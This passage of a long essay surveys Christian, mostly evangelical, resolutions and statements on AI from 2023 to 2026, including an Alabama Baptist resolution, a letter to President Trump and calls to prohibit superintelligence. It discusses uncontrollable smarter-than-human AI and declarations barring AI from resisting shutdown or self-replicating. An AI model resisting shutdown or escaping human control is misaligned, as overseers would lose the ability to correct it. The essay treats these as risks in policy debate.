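Messengers to the Alabama Baptist State Convention, a state body of Southern Baptist churches, adopted a resolution "On artificial intelligence, human dignity and faithful stewardship" at their meeting in Trussville on 17 and 18 November 2026. They made no changes to the committee's text, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026).

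The messengers defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system, "by whatever name it may be called", whose content, predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions influence the real or virtual world (quoted in Yaffee, 2026, *'No machine bears the image of God'*). This definition doesn't name superintelligence but would include it, so whatever the messengers asked of AI in general also applies to superintelligence.

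They affirmed that AI is a tool for people to use under the lordship of Christ, "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty" and not to be trusted as a replacement for God or for human wisdom and relationships. This reassures readers about God's sovereignty but, like the doctrine of providence, does not rule out a disaster for humans. Calling AI a tool is less helpful, because the dispute about superintelligence is partly about whether it would remain a tool, which a definition cannot settle.

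The messengers praised Alabama's governor, attorney general and legislature for their efforts to protect minors and vulnerable people, and urged officials to seek advice from Baptist pastors, parents and theologians. They also urged AI developers and elected leaders at every level to be open, wise and patient enough that the "rate of development" does not hinder people's ability to understand, test and govern AI.

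The Alabama standard goes beyond accountability. Suppose a company releases a more powerful model every month, but independent testers need three months to examine each one. A rule of accountability would require someone at the company to answer for any harm, but it would not slow the releases. Under the Alabama standard, the schedule itself is at fault even before any harm occurs, because development is moving faster than testing. "Govern" also comes close to meaning control in the strict sense, since people can hardly govern a system they cannot direct or correct. None of the national Southern Baptist texts contains a comparable request about the pace of development.

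It still falls well short of a ban. The company in the example could comply by releasing a model every three months, and could still reach superintelligence, though more slowly. The messengers set no level of ability that would trigger a halt, and did not say who should do the testing or what should happen when a system fails. They wanted officials to act in agreement with developers, which suggests cooperation more than compulsion. Unlike supporters of a conditional prohibition, the Alabama messengers assumed that building would continue and asked for a manageable speed.

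The difference would shrink if some system proved impossible to understand or test, however slowly it was developed. Read literally, the clause would then require developers to stop, because no pace of development would meet its standard. An Alabama Baptist who wanted a pause on superintelligence could make that argument from the text, but there is no sign that the messengers had that reading in mind. They listed the common good, the preservation of truth and the dignity of human work as the goods at stake, and did not mention human survival. *The Alabama Baptist* summarised the resolution as a warning about deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots and a call for oversight, and did not mention the pace of development.

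The resolution represents only the views of the messengers present, but it is the first sign that a Southern Baptist assembly would vote to call for more than responsible use of AI. No similar resolution from another state convention that autumn is known, although some may exist.

### Other denominations

The Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod (LCMS) is a conservative Lutheran denomination, and not all of its members would call themselves evangelicals. Its delegates met in Phoenix in July 2026 and adopted a resolution "To Address Uses of Artificial Intelligence" with 96.21% of the vote, according to LCMS Reporter's *Convention news Monday July 20* (2026). That was the largest majority among the committee's five resolutions that day, which included one condemning political violence. The title refers to the uses of AI, not its development.

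In December 2024 the LCMS Commission on Theology and Church Relations (2024) adopted a study document on online technology. The document says that a firm position on most fast-changing technologies in church life would be "difficult, if not impossible". LCMS Montana District's *Resolution 3-01* (2025), by contrast, warns of a "wolf in technological clothing". It calls on the leaders of each congregation to declare that their congregation will not accept AI-created sermons "under any circumstances", and it asks the national convention to adopt the same position.

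This prohibition concerns preaching, and it is much firmer than anything Southern Baptists wrote about AI. Churches have reason to be bolder about preaching because a congregation can refuse a machine-written sermon and discipline a pastor who preaches one, but it has no authority over an AI laboratory.

Other bodies have addressed more practical matters. The Church of God of Prophecy's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets rules for the Pentecostal denomination's staff. They may use free AI tools only for general, non-confidential purposes, and must check with the IT department that a tool is approved before entering any of the organisation's data. A briefing paper for the Sydney Anglican Synod, the assembly of a strongly evangelical Australian diocese, starts from a more theological point, the image of God. Its compilers disclosed that they had used AI to help shape the material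 and had reviewed its contributions several times, and they called this a case study in responsible use.

The table lists the resolutions, statements and policies in order of date.

| Date | Body | Authority | Superhuman AI | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Southern Baptist Convention | Messengers' vote; does not bind churches | Not mentioned; machines may surpass humans "in particular ways" | Utmost care in developing, regulating and using AI; human dignity at the centre of any rules |
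| June 2025 | LCMS Montana District | Text for a district convention | Subject is sermons | Congregations to refuse AI-created sermons |
| June 2026 | Lifeway and other SBC leaders | Leaders' statement; no vote by messengers | Not mentioned | Ministers to use AI openly and never as a substitute for personal ministry |
| July 2026 | Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod | Delegates' vote, 96.21% in favour | Title refers only to "uses" | To "address uses" of AI, according to the title |
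| July 2026 | Church of God of Prophecy | Internal staff policy | Subject is office work | Staff to use approved tools and protect confidential data |
| November 2026 | Alabama Baptist State Convention | Messengers' vote; does not bind churches | Not named, but the definition of AI would include it | Development no faster than people can understand, test and govern AI; protection of minors |

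## The May 2025 letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025, a group of mostly evangelical leaders published an open letter to President Trump, "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership". They told him that they did not want AI to slow down, but they also rejected smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control, a possibility that neither the 2019 statement nor the 2023 resolution had mentioned. In November 2026, by contrast, Alabama Baptists asked that AI develop no faster than people can govern it.

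### Who signed it

Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference led the effort. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and Moore had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign. Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, also signed, as did Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, though Clay's signature did not commit his denomination.

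The list of signers grew slowly. NewsBusters' *'Divine Providence' Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025) reported a dozen on the first day, and Fox News reported 18 about ten days later. A later copy of the letter, on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) page, has 32 names and a form for adding more.

The signers write as "Christian leaders of the USA" and call themselves "evangelicals, and other Christians". The longer list fits neither description exactly, since it includes a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, a retired Church of England vicar and a man who identifies himself only as "Christian and father". The form also invites leaders of other faiths to sign in solidarity.

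Nine of the 32 list a role in the Assemblies of God or in Rodriguez's organisation. None lists an office in the Southern Baptist Convention or the National Association of Evangelicals. The letter is therefore better evidence of what Moore's and Rodriguez's circles would support than of evangelical opinion in general.

### From providence to an advisory council

The signers first call Trump "the AI President" and say he leads the world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". Near the end, they tell him that God has positioned him for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the book of Esther, in which Mordecai urges the queen to risk her life to save her people from massacre. Perrigo called the letter's language adulatory, which is fair, but the allusion also implies a duty, because Mordecai warns Esther not to stay silent. The appeal to providence does not support any particular AI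 policy, because if God governs all events, he also governed the elections of presidents who disagreed with Trump.

The letter then discusses the promise and peril of AI, which it compares with the Industrial Revolution. It says the peril grows as the world approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). In support, it cites warnings from hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, Elon Musk's fears, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI might plausibly end the world. It also mentions Pope Leo XIV's interest in the subject. It does not appeal to the image of God, dominion, idolatry or the Tower of Babel.

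Despite these warnings, the signers want the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted the United States to move faster than any other country, and he complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had effectively stopped American nuclear power for 30 years.

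The signers write of the race with other countries: "There is no alternative. We must win." They add that this must not be "a victory at any cost". They want America to move fast on AI tools for medicine and other everyday needs, and they reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

They also say that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. The 2019 signers made a similar point about lives of pure leisure. This objection would apply even to a perfectly obedient superintelligence.

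The letter's main request is that Trump convene an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. People of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive would take part. Moore told The Christian Post that the council should be non-partisan and independent of lobbyists.

Such a council could only advise. It could object to a company's plan to build a machine nobody could control, but it could not stop the company. The signers did not ask for a law against the machines they rejected, or for tests of whether new systems could be controlled.

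### What it would mean to win

The usual argument for racing, given in a US Senate Commerce Committee document, is that the United States must beat China because the country that leads in AI will shape the global order of the twenty-first century. Some Christians have another reason to worry about a Chinese victory. *AI and Christian Persecution* (2023), a post on a pastor's website, describes China's mass surveillance as an ominous picture of how AI might affect persecuted believers.

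The argument holds only if the leading country controls what it builds. If American engineers lost control of a superintelligence, the result would be a disaster even if the United States had built it before China. The signers can therefore want the United States to win the race and still oppose building machines that no one can control.

A verifiable agreement to stop would serve both the United States and its rival better than a race to build superhuman AI. If both countries race because they expect somebody to build it anyway, each one's haste confirms the other's fears, and both have less time to make it safe. A supporter of the race could still argue that a careful American laboratory is safer than a careless foreign one, which is a serious argument if the rival would go ahead whatever America did. The signers do not propose an agreement to stop, and they never mention China by name.

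The signers also do not define the goal of the race. Perrigo reported that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. If the signers mean that race, they are asking America to build something very close to what they warn against. If they mean a race to lead in medicine, industry and defence, America might win with limited AI tools.

The letter can therefore be read in two ways. The first is that America should compete only in tool AI and not build superhuman machines. The contrast between "tools" and "machines" supports this reading, as does the warning about a world without work, since even a controllable superintelligence could make work unnecessary. The signers also say that creating intelligence beyond human capabilities raises "profound theological and ethical questions", which engineers could not settle by proving that they could switch it off.

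The letter can also be read as saying that America should build superhuman AI once people know how to control it. The best evidence for this reading is the phrase "that nobody knows how to control", which signers who objected to every smarter-than-human machine could have left out. The signers also write of approaching AGI and want the theological questions "thoughtfully considered", but they don't ask anyone to stop. Moore's complaint about nuclear power also supports this reading, since he regretted that fear had halted a useful technology.

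The wording slightly favours the control-first reading. A supporter of the tools-only reading could answer that the phrase describes all smarter-than-human machines, because in 2025 nobody knew how to control one. Like conditional prohibition and permanent refusal, the two readings would differ in practice only if engineers learned to control such machines.

A rival's progress would make both positions harder to defend. If a Chinese laboratory were a year away from superintelligence, the tools-only reading would have America go on improving its medicines and software while China built the more powerful machine. America would lose the race if China could control that machine, and would be in danger despite its own restraint if China could not. A tools-only policy therefore also needs some way to stop the rival from building superintelligence.

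Under the control-first reading, the danger is that America would use "We must win" as a reason to accept weaker evidence of safety if its engineers needed three more years to learn how to control superhuman AI. The signers set no standard for that evidence and named nobody to judge it, so the decision could easily fall to a company competing to build the AI.

The signers insist on victory, then immediately introduce their limit with "However", which suggests that the limit should prevail. If so, America must sometimes be willing to come second, and the claim that there is "no alternative" to winning is not literally true. The letter is consistent as long as the best controllable AI is enough to win. If it is not, Trump could quote the letter to defend either winning or keeping to the limit. Moore used stronger words in October 2025, when he backed a prohibition on superintelligence until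 it is safe.

### The Future of Life Institute's part

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosts the letter, and Perrigo reported that FLI representatives shared the text with journalists. According to FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the launch took place alongside a panel at the Catholic University of America in Washington. Moore spoke there with FLI president Max Tegmark and Suhail Khan of Microsoft, and the head of FLI's work on religion moderated. FLI was also a leading sponsor of the conference, as the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and religious liberty* (2025) shows.

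One view of this partnership is that FLI already had a secular message and found evangelical leaders willing to repeat it. Seven months before the letter, Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church to distinguish helpful AI tools from the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI" that people could lose control of. The letter's central sentence makes nearly the same distinction, and most of the authorities it cites on the danger come from the technology industry.

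*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in The Dossier, makes a similar charge about AI safety groups' later approaches to American conservatives, though it does not discuss the 2025 letter. It calls the campaign group Humans First "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement, and links FLI to the recruitment of one of the group's founders. But it concedes that the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck came to their fears about AI through "a distinctly conservative and biblical lens".

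The other view is that evangelicals and FLI shared a concern. Perrigo wrote that religious and AI safety groups "share some of the same worries". Moore had warned the Christian broadcaster CBN about autonomous weapons in March 2023, more than two years before the letter, and he feared a world in which "the machines make the decisions for themselves". That worry is narrower than superintelligence, but it is also about losing control. FLI treats the race to AGI as part of the danger, so the letter's insistence on winning is further evidence that FLI did not simply dictate the text. Tegmark's phrase "digital god" also shows that each side borrowed from the other.

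Most likely, Moore's concern was his own and FLI helped supply the words for it. That doesn't make the letter's argument unsound. But the signers gave almost no biblical reasons for rejecting uncontrollable machines, so their letter is poor evidence that evangelical theology leads to that conclusion.

The Future of Life Institute later offered up to $1.5 million for religious projects on AI, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* quoted the letter's central sentence as an example of a moral red line. Applicants had to propose red lines but could choose their own.

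The Gospel Coalition won a grant to address the "theologically sound use of AI" in a podcast, a women's conference and training for ministry leaders. A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will teach pastors about the dangers of social AI. Other grants support work with evangelical leaders worldwide and small groups in American churches. FLI does not describe the Gospel Coalition and Wheaton projects as campaigns against superintelligence. Still, if groups FLI funds later adopt its red line, their agreement will be weaker evidence of an independent evangelical view.

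FLI also brought church leaders together with trade unionists, progressives and Trump supporters at a private conference in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 people attended, and the meeting led to a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that FLI's new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

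### How people responded

The White House is not known to have replied directly. Trump already wanted America to win the AI race, and the White House has publicised his declaration at an AI summit that it would. The signers' limit was less welcome. Perrigo wrote that David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, had warned that regulation would threaten America's position, and that many of the White House's AI advisers dismissed the risk of a smarter-than-human machine escaping control.

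The letter had no visible effect on that outlook. A year later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most people in the White House still thought America would win by keeping regulation light. In September 2026, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* (Aaron, 2026) reported that Trump still opposed slowing AI development, a position consistent with the signers' advice.

Journalists disagreed about what the signers had told Trump. Fox News reported that evangelical leaders had praised him while cautioning him to develop AI responsibly. NewsBusters said they implored him to prevent harmful technology. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) placed the letter among Christian efforts to win guardrails that Trump and his allies in the technology industry opposed. All three accounts have some basis in the letter, which combines lavish praise with a warning and is vague about policy.

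Few critics seem to have answered the letter directly. NewsBusters found it ironic that the signers cited Musk's fears while he was promoting a humanoid robot. Munroe (2026), in *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*, complained more broadly about AI without guardrails and thought people "should be screaming from the rooftops".

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's supporters sent him a much firmer request, asking that the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) reported that the signers included more than 30 pastors. Their proposal would let officials block the release of a dangerous model, a power that Moore and Rodriguez had not requested for their council.

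## Evangelical support for a prohibition until superintelligence is safe

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Its signers included Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), and Johnnie Moore, who had told President Trump five months earlier that America must win the AI race. Both men were in Rome that day, signing a statement by Christian and Jewish leaders with much the same demand. Kim and Moore gave different reasons for backing the ban, and the difference would matter if engineers learned to control superintelligence.

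FLI's copy of the announcement is dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on launch day in October.

### One sentence and two conditions

In a single sentence, the statement's signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and say that nobody should lift it until two conditions are both met: most scientists agree that the work will be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it.

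The words "will be done" require more than proof that a safe method exists. Suppose scientists found a safe way to build superintelligence that cost ten times as much as the dangerous way. They could agree that companies are able to build it safely but doubt that companies would choose the more expensive method.

The signers say the ban must not end until both conditions are met, but they do not promise to support ending it then. People who would never accept superintelligence can therefore sign, as can people who hope to see it built in ten years.

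The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signer, said in FLI's announcement that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said it would simply make companies take adequate precautions with a technology that they themselves see as carrying a significant risk of wiping out humanity. Laws on medicines similarly bar a company from selling a new drug until trials show that it is safe enough.

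The comparison with medicines fits the condition about safety better than the one about public support. Regulators approve a safe drug whether or not the public is enthusiastic about it, and Russell's summary leaves out public support. Drug companies are also allowed to make a new drug to test it, whereas FLI's signers want to prohibit development itself.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected more to the condition "until proven safe" than to the ban itself. In an exchange that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signers had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He did not understand how existing research could continue in practice under the condition. Ball's objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who had worked at OpenAI, because he had thought the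 condition was a compromise meant to win over people like Ball.

Mowshowitz, who also signed, thinks the ban would not affect ordinary AI. He reads it as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so researchers could keep studying safety in weaker systems. He doubts that anyone could ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

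That answers part of Ball's objection, since the signers ask for consensus rather than proof. But tests on weaker systems might never persuade most scientists that a far more capable one is safe, and the conditional prohibition would then be permanent in practice. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article suspected this would happen and asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met such conditions.

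The signers name no law, country or agency, and they do not say how much public support counts as strong. FLI said it wanted to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, defended the lack of detail by saying that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He also feared that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power.

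### Moore's reasons and Kim's

FLI published comments from both men with its announcement. Moore wrote that creating superintelligent machines is "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary".

Proof that superintelligence is safe would answer the objection that it is dangerous. The objection that it is unnecessary depends on what tool AI can do, and would weaken if tool AI failed against some terrible disease. Lack of need is also a poor reason for a ban by itself, since people are free to make many things that nobody needs. It helps Moore's case mainly by removing the justification for taking the risk. But if creating superintelligence is immoral in itself, neither a reliable off switch nor public support would make it right.

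Moore did not explain why he considers building superintelligence immoral. He listed immorality alongside danger, so the more natural reading is that he meant it as a separate charge. But he may have meant that gambling with everyone's lives is immoral, in which case building superintelligence would stop being immoral once it was safe. Among the signers whose comments Hardin included in the announcement, only Moore called building superintelligence immoral. Other signers agreed with him that it was unnecessary, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also used the phrase "completely unnecessary".

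Kim warned that racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" could undermine AI's great potential to relieve suffering. He wanted people to use the technology to help others rather than rush to build machines they cannot control.

Kim's stated complaints about a reckless race and loss of control would no longer apply if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would obey its operators, the public approved, and legislators set moral limits on its use. He would need a new reason to keep objecting. Moore would still have a reason if he meant immorality as a separate objection.

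Proof of safety alone might not satisfy Kim, though. A controllable superintelligence could obey a tyrant, and neither of the statement's two conditions guarantees "morally informed parameters". Kim did not say what these parameters should be. If one were that only humans may ever govern, his position would be close to permanent refusal, but his comment does not go that far.

The American public divides in a similar way. FLI reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows that this figure combines the 30% of US adults who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Nearly half of the 64% therefore opposed ever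 developing it, not just developing it before it is safe.

### What Moore added to his letter

The first half of Moore's comment repeated, almost word for word, the May letter's sentence about useful tools and uncontrollable machines. His next sentence, about danger and immorality, was new, and it applies to superintelligent machines without any qualification about control. He had also moved from requesting an advisory council to supporting a prohibition.

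This favours the tools-only reading of the letter, at least as a guide to Moore's own opinion. The theologian Ted Peters, who also signed the letter, read it similarly, writing in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) that it asked for guardrails to stop development "before a monster gets loose". But this phrase describes an AI that nobody controls, so even Peters leaves open what the signers would say about one that is under control.

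Moore may have changed his mind between May and October, or he may have put the point more gently to a president he hoped to persuade. He could want America to lead in AI tools and every country to stay out of the race to superintelligence without contradicting himself. But to hold both positions he needs a ban that also binds America's rivals, and the statement does not explain how to get one.

His signature put him at odds with an administration he had helped bring to power. Transformer described him as one of Trump's earliest supporters and noted that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

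### The Joint Statement in Rome

The Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence came out of a two-day summit of about 40 religious leaders, scholars and AI experts in Rome. The American Security Foundation hosted the meeting and organised the statement. Moore, Kim and Gabriel Salguero signed it.

Sources give different dates for the signing. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025), reported from the summit, places it on Wednesday 22 October 2025, as do its photo captions and Peters. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives 23 October, the date of the Ethics and Public Policy Center's press release *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025), which announced two signatures. The report from the summit is the better evidence, so the signing took place on 22 October, the day FLI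 launched its own statement.

The National Association of Evangelicals calls the Joint Statement the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but that is the title of an earlier text, from 2020, which the Joint Statement cites.

The signers set out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. None of these would necessarily exclude superintelligence, since a system could be accurate, transparent, private and secure while outperforming every human. Under the fifth principle, the signers reject AI systems that replace human friends, romantic partners and religious authorities, but a company could follow that rule and still build a superhuman AI scientist.

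In a separate passage, the signers say that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public", and they call this a "collective moral red line". They also say that companies, governments and believers must all ensure that AI remains under human control. This goes beyond the 2019 statement's demand for accountability, because naming someone to take the blame would not keep AI under human control.

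Salguero had also endorsed the 2019 statement, which sets no limit on AI's abilities. The conditional prohibition he later signed does not contradict it.

Unlike FLI's one-sentence statement, the Joint Statement has a theological foundation. Its signers say that God formed all people in his image, which gives them dignity, a capacity to "co-create with the Divine" and a responsibility to steward the world. People therefore have reason to build AI as co-creators and to stay in charge of it as stewards. The signers add that people must refuse to worship AI "no matter its achievements", which concerns how people treat AI rather than whether it should exist.

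The passage on superintelligence has more in common with FLI's campaign. It defines superintelligence almost exactly as FLI's announcement does, and its conditions cover the same points. Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI who signed FLI's statement, helped open the Rome summit. The two documents therefore cannot be treated as having reached the same principle independently. But the signers in Rome wrote of a moral line on which humans must agree. In that passage, they did not use the word "prohibition" or give scientists a special role in deciding when to lift one.

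They also wrote, "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." Earlier in the same passage they described superintelligence as AI that "moves beyond tools". The signers probably thought that a superintelligence under reliable human control would still be a tool. Otherwise the two remarks would imply that superintelligence could never serve humanity, which would be a reason to refuse it permanently, and the word "until" would have little purpose.

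Some signers put other dangers ahead of superintelligence. Kristine Torjesen, the president of BioLogos, an organisation that promotes harmony between science and Christian faith, cited love of neighbour, protection of the vulnerable and care for creation as her reasons for signing. According to Christian Daily, the dangers she described included biased answers from chatbots and facial recognition used against minorities. She called for an international ban specifically on AI that wages war autonomously.

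The summit's practical plans were also about AI that people already use. Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities would build a tool to grade how accurately and respectfully AI models treat religion. Tyler Deaton, the American Security Foundation's founder, told Deseret News that the goal was to use believers' power as consumers to make AI laboratories change. Consumers who can punish a company for a chatbot that insults their faith have much less power over a superintelligence that a laboratory is building for its own use, because nobody is buying it yet.

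### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Moore and Kim supported the ban again on 4 March 2026, when the coalition that FLI had gathered in New Orleans released the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals, which is separate from the NAE, also endorsed the declaration. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) counts 33 principles in the declaration, on subjects from monopolies to childhood.

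*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition, with both of its conditions, in a principle headed "No Superintelligence Race". It requires scientific consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely and controllably, where the October statement had "will be done". Taken literally, the new version is easier to satisfy, because scientists would not have to predict whether companies would use the safe method. The change in meaning may be unintentional.

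The declaration forbids designers outright from letting AI systems replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. It also says that nobody should grant AI legal personhood or design a system that would deserve it. These rules are unconditional, but the prohibition on superintelligence lasts only until it is proven safe. The drafters probably chose that condition deliberately, perhaps to keep together a coalition that disagreed about what should happen after proof of safety.

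The rules on control would also limit what kind of superintelligence anyone could build once the ban ended. Humans would need the authority and the ability to understand, guide and override it, and operators would need a way to shut it down promptly. A machine whose plans nobody could understand would break these rules even if it had never harmed anyone.

Endorsing the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is weaker evidence of support for the ban than signing the October statement. According to the declaration, signatories agree with "the spirit" of its 33 principles, so a person might endorse them all because of the ones about children. This matters mainly for people who endorsed only the declaration, since Moore and Kim had already signed the October statement, which is solely about the ban.

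According to its website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. A poll published with it found that 69% of 1,004 likely voters favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. An October poll found 64%, but it surveyed adults in general and offered different answer options, so the two figures do not show that opinion had shifted.

### Kim's emphasis in 2026

The American Security Foundation held a second summit in Athens in May 2026. Gong (2026), an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, gave the speech *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility* there on 26 May. Participants reaffirmed the Joint Statement and launched Moral Compass, an initiative to bring religious and technical communities together, train leaders and develop ways to measure AI systems against ethical and religious values. The National Association of Evangelicals' report,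 *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, quotes Kim as saying that the Joint Statement had given the coalition "a shared moral vocabulary". The report lists the five principles but leaves out the red line.

Kim also summarised the Rome statement by its five principles in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a July article for the Wall Street Journal. He argued that the market alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity, and that religious communities should help to shape public policy. He wrote that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake".

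A prohibition on superintelligence is a brake on one kind of AI, though Kim could reply that a guardrail also stops a driver from going over a cliff while leaving the rest of the road open. The guardrail metaphor fits his comment of the previous October, in which he welcomed the technology and objected to a careless race. It would be a poor fit for a permanent refusal to build superintelligence, which Moore's word "immoral" describes much better.

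Kim's main argument in the article is about the image of God. In the ancient Near East, he wrote, kings used the idea to legitimise their power, and Genesis extended that royal dignity to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike. An opponent of superintelligence could argue from this that if a few companies owned a machine that outperformed everyone, they might regain the kind of superiority that Genesis took away from kings. This argument would also apply to a controllable superintelligence, but the objection would be to the owners' power, and broad public ownership might answer it.

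Kim continued to support the ban in 2026, endorsing it again in March and reaffirming the Joint Statement in May. But when he explained evangelical concerns to a general audience, he wrote about dignity and good policy, on which far more evangelicals already agree than on the ban.

### Who signed for whom

The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration distinguished between organisational and individual supporters. Hardin lists the Congress of Christian Leaders among the organisations, so the network itself was committed, as well as Moore, its president. Kim is listed as an individual endorser, with the NAE as his affiliation, so his endorsement did not commit the association. The October statement had likewise presented its supporters, including Moore and Kim, as experts and public figures.

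Torjesen signed the Joint Statement on behalf of BioLogos. The National Association of Evangelicals lists the statement among its AI resources and describes it as signed by "NAE President Walter Kim". However, the association's published account of its work with Congress on AI does not include a request for a ban on superintelligence. Its report on the Rome summit mentions independent evaluation of AI systems, protections for children and safeguards against AI that replaces spiritual authorities. The association has thus promoted a document that contains the ban without arguing for the ban in its own name.

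FLI's announcements, Deseret News and Christian Daily name no Southern Baptist office-holder among the evangelical signers. Individual Southern Baptists may well have signed the October statement, which had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. But an official who wanted to sign for a Southern Baptist Convention agency would have had no resolution to cite in support.

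## The evangelical case for never building superintelligence

A few evangelicals object to superintelligence for reasons that would still apply if engineers learned to control it. Very few of them conclude that nobody should ever build it, and no known church body does. Four biblical arguments could support that conclusion: that superintelligence repeats the pride of Babel, that people will make an idol of it, that it would take over the dominion God gave to humans, and that it would deprive people of the work God calls them to do. The dominion argument is the best of these, but it more clearly supports refusing to let a machine rule than refusing to build one.

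### Who refuses it

The clearest refusal comes from Chris Goswami, founder of the AI Christian Partnership, in an article for the British magazine Premier Christianity, apparently from late 2025. He wants people to embrace narrow AI, meaning systems that do one thing very well, such as checking cancer scans, while "refusing AGI or any attempt to create conscious machines". His refusal starts at AGI, a level below superintelligence, and he names no condition that would lift it.

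Goswami is not hostile to AI in general. In October 2026 he told Mbah, a Christian Today reporter, why churches need to engage with it now (*We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit*).

Goswami's reasons are more conditional than his conclusion. He takes his main argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if someone creates an AI smarter than all of humanity and indifferent to people, humanity will die out because people will be in its way. That argument would not apply to a machine that engineers could show cared about people or would reliably obey them. Goswami mentions Babel to explain why the builders don't stop: he thinks the prospect of such power intoxicates them. He does not develop it into a reason why building a controllable AGI would be wrong.

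John Wyatt, a member of the same partnership, told Evangelicals Now that the danger of extinction "seems overblown", though he thought AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. An evangelical who agreed with Wyatt would need another reason to refuse superintelligence permanently.

In *Christians Facing the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Stanko Jambrek, who works at a Bible institute in Zagreb, writes that scientists who try to make machines like humans or like God are interfering with God's part in creation and opposing him, "much like Satan". Adding an off switch to such a machine would not meet this objection. But Jambrek also calls technology inherently good, and he asks Christians for prayer and discernment rather than a ban. He recommends the 2019 statement, whose signers set no limit on what AI may be able to do. Jambrek therefore comes closer than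 Goswami to rejecting superintelligence on moral grounds, but Goswami comes closer to a policy of never building it.

Joanna Ng, a former head of research at IBM Canada who now runs an AI company, took a similar view in Christianity Today in 2020. She objected to making superintelligence the ultimate goal of AI and wanted engineers to build systems that work with people, but she did not ask for a ban either. Johnnie Moore may belong in the same group, given his use of the word "immoral".

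Nobody knows how many evangelicals agree with Goswami. Few others who have published on the subject share his view, and none of the church resolutions and statements issued since 2019 permanently rules out building superintelligence. The Christian scientists and thinkers whom Evangelicals Now interviewed in September 2026 agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer, a position Goswami could share, since he accepts narrow AI.

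### Babel

Ng gives the argument from Babel in its simplest form. With its unstated step added, it has four premises:

1. The people of Babel built their tower to make a name for themselves and to be independent of God.
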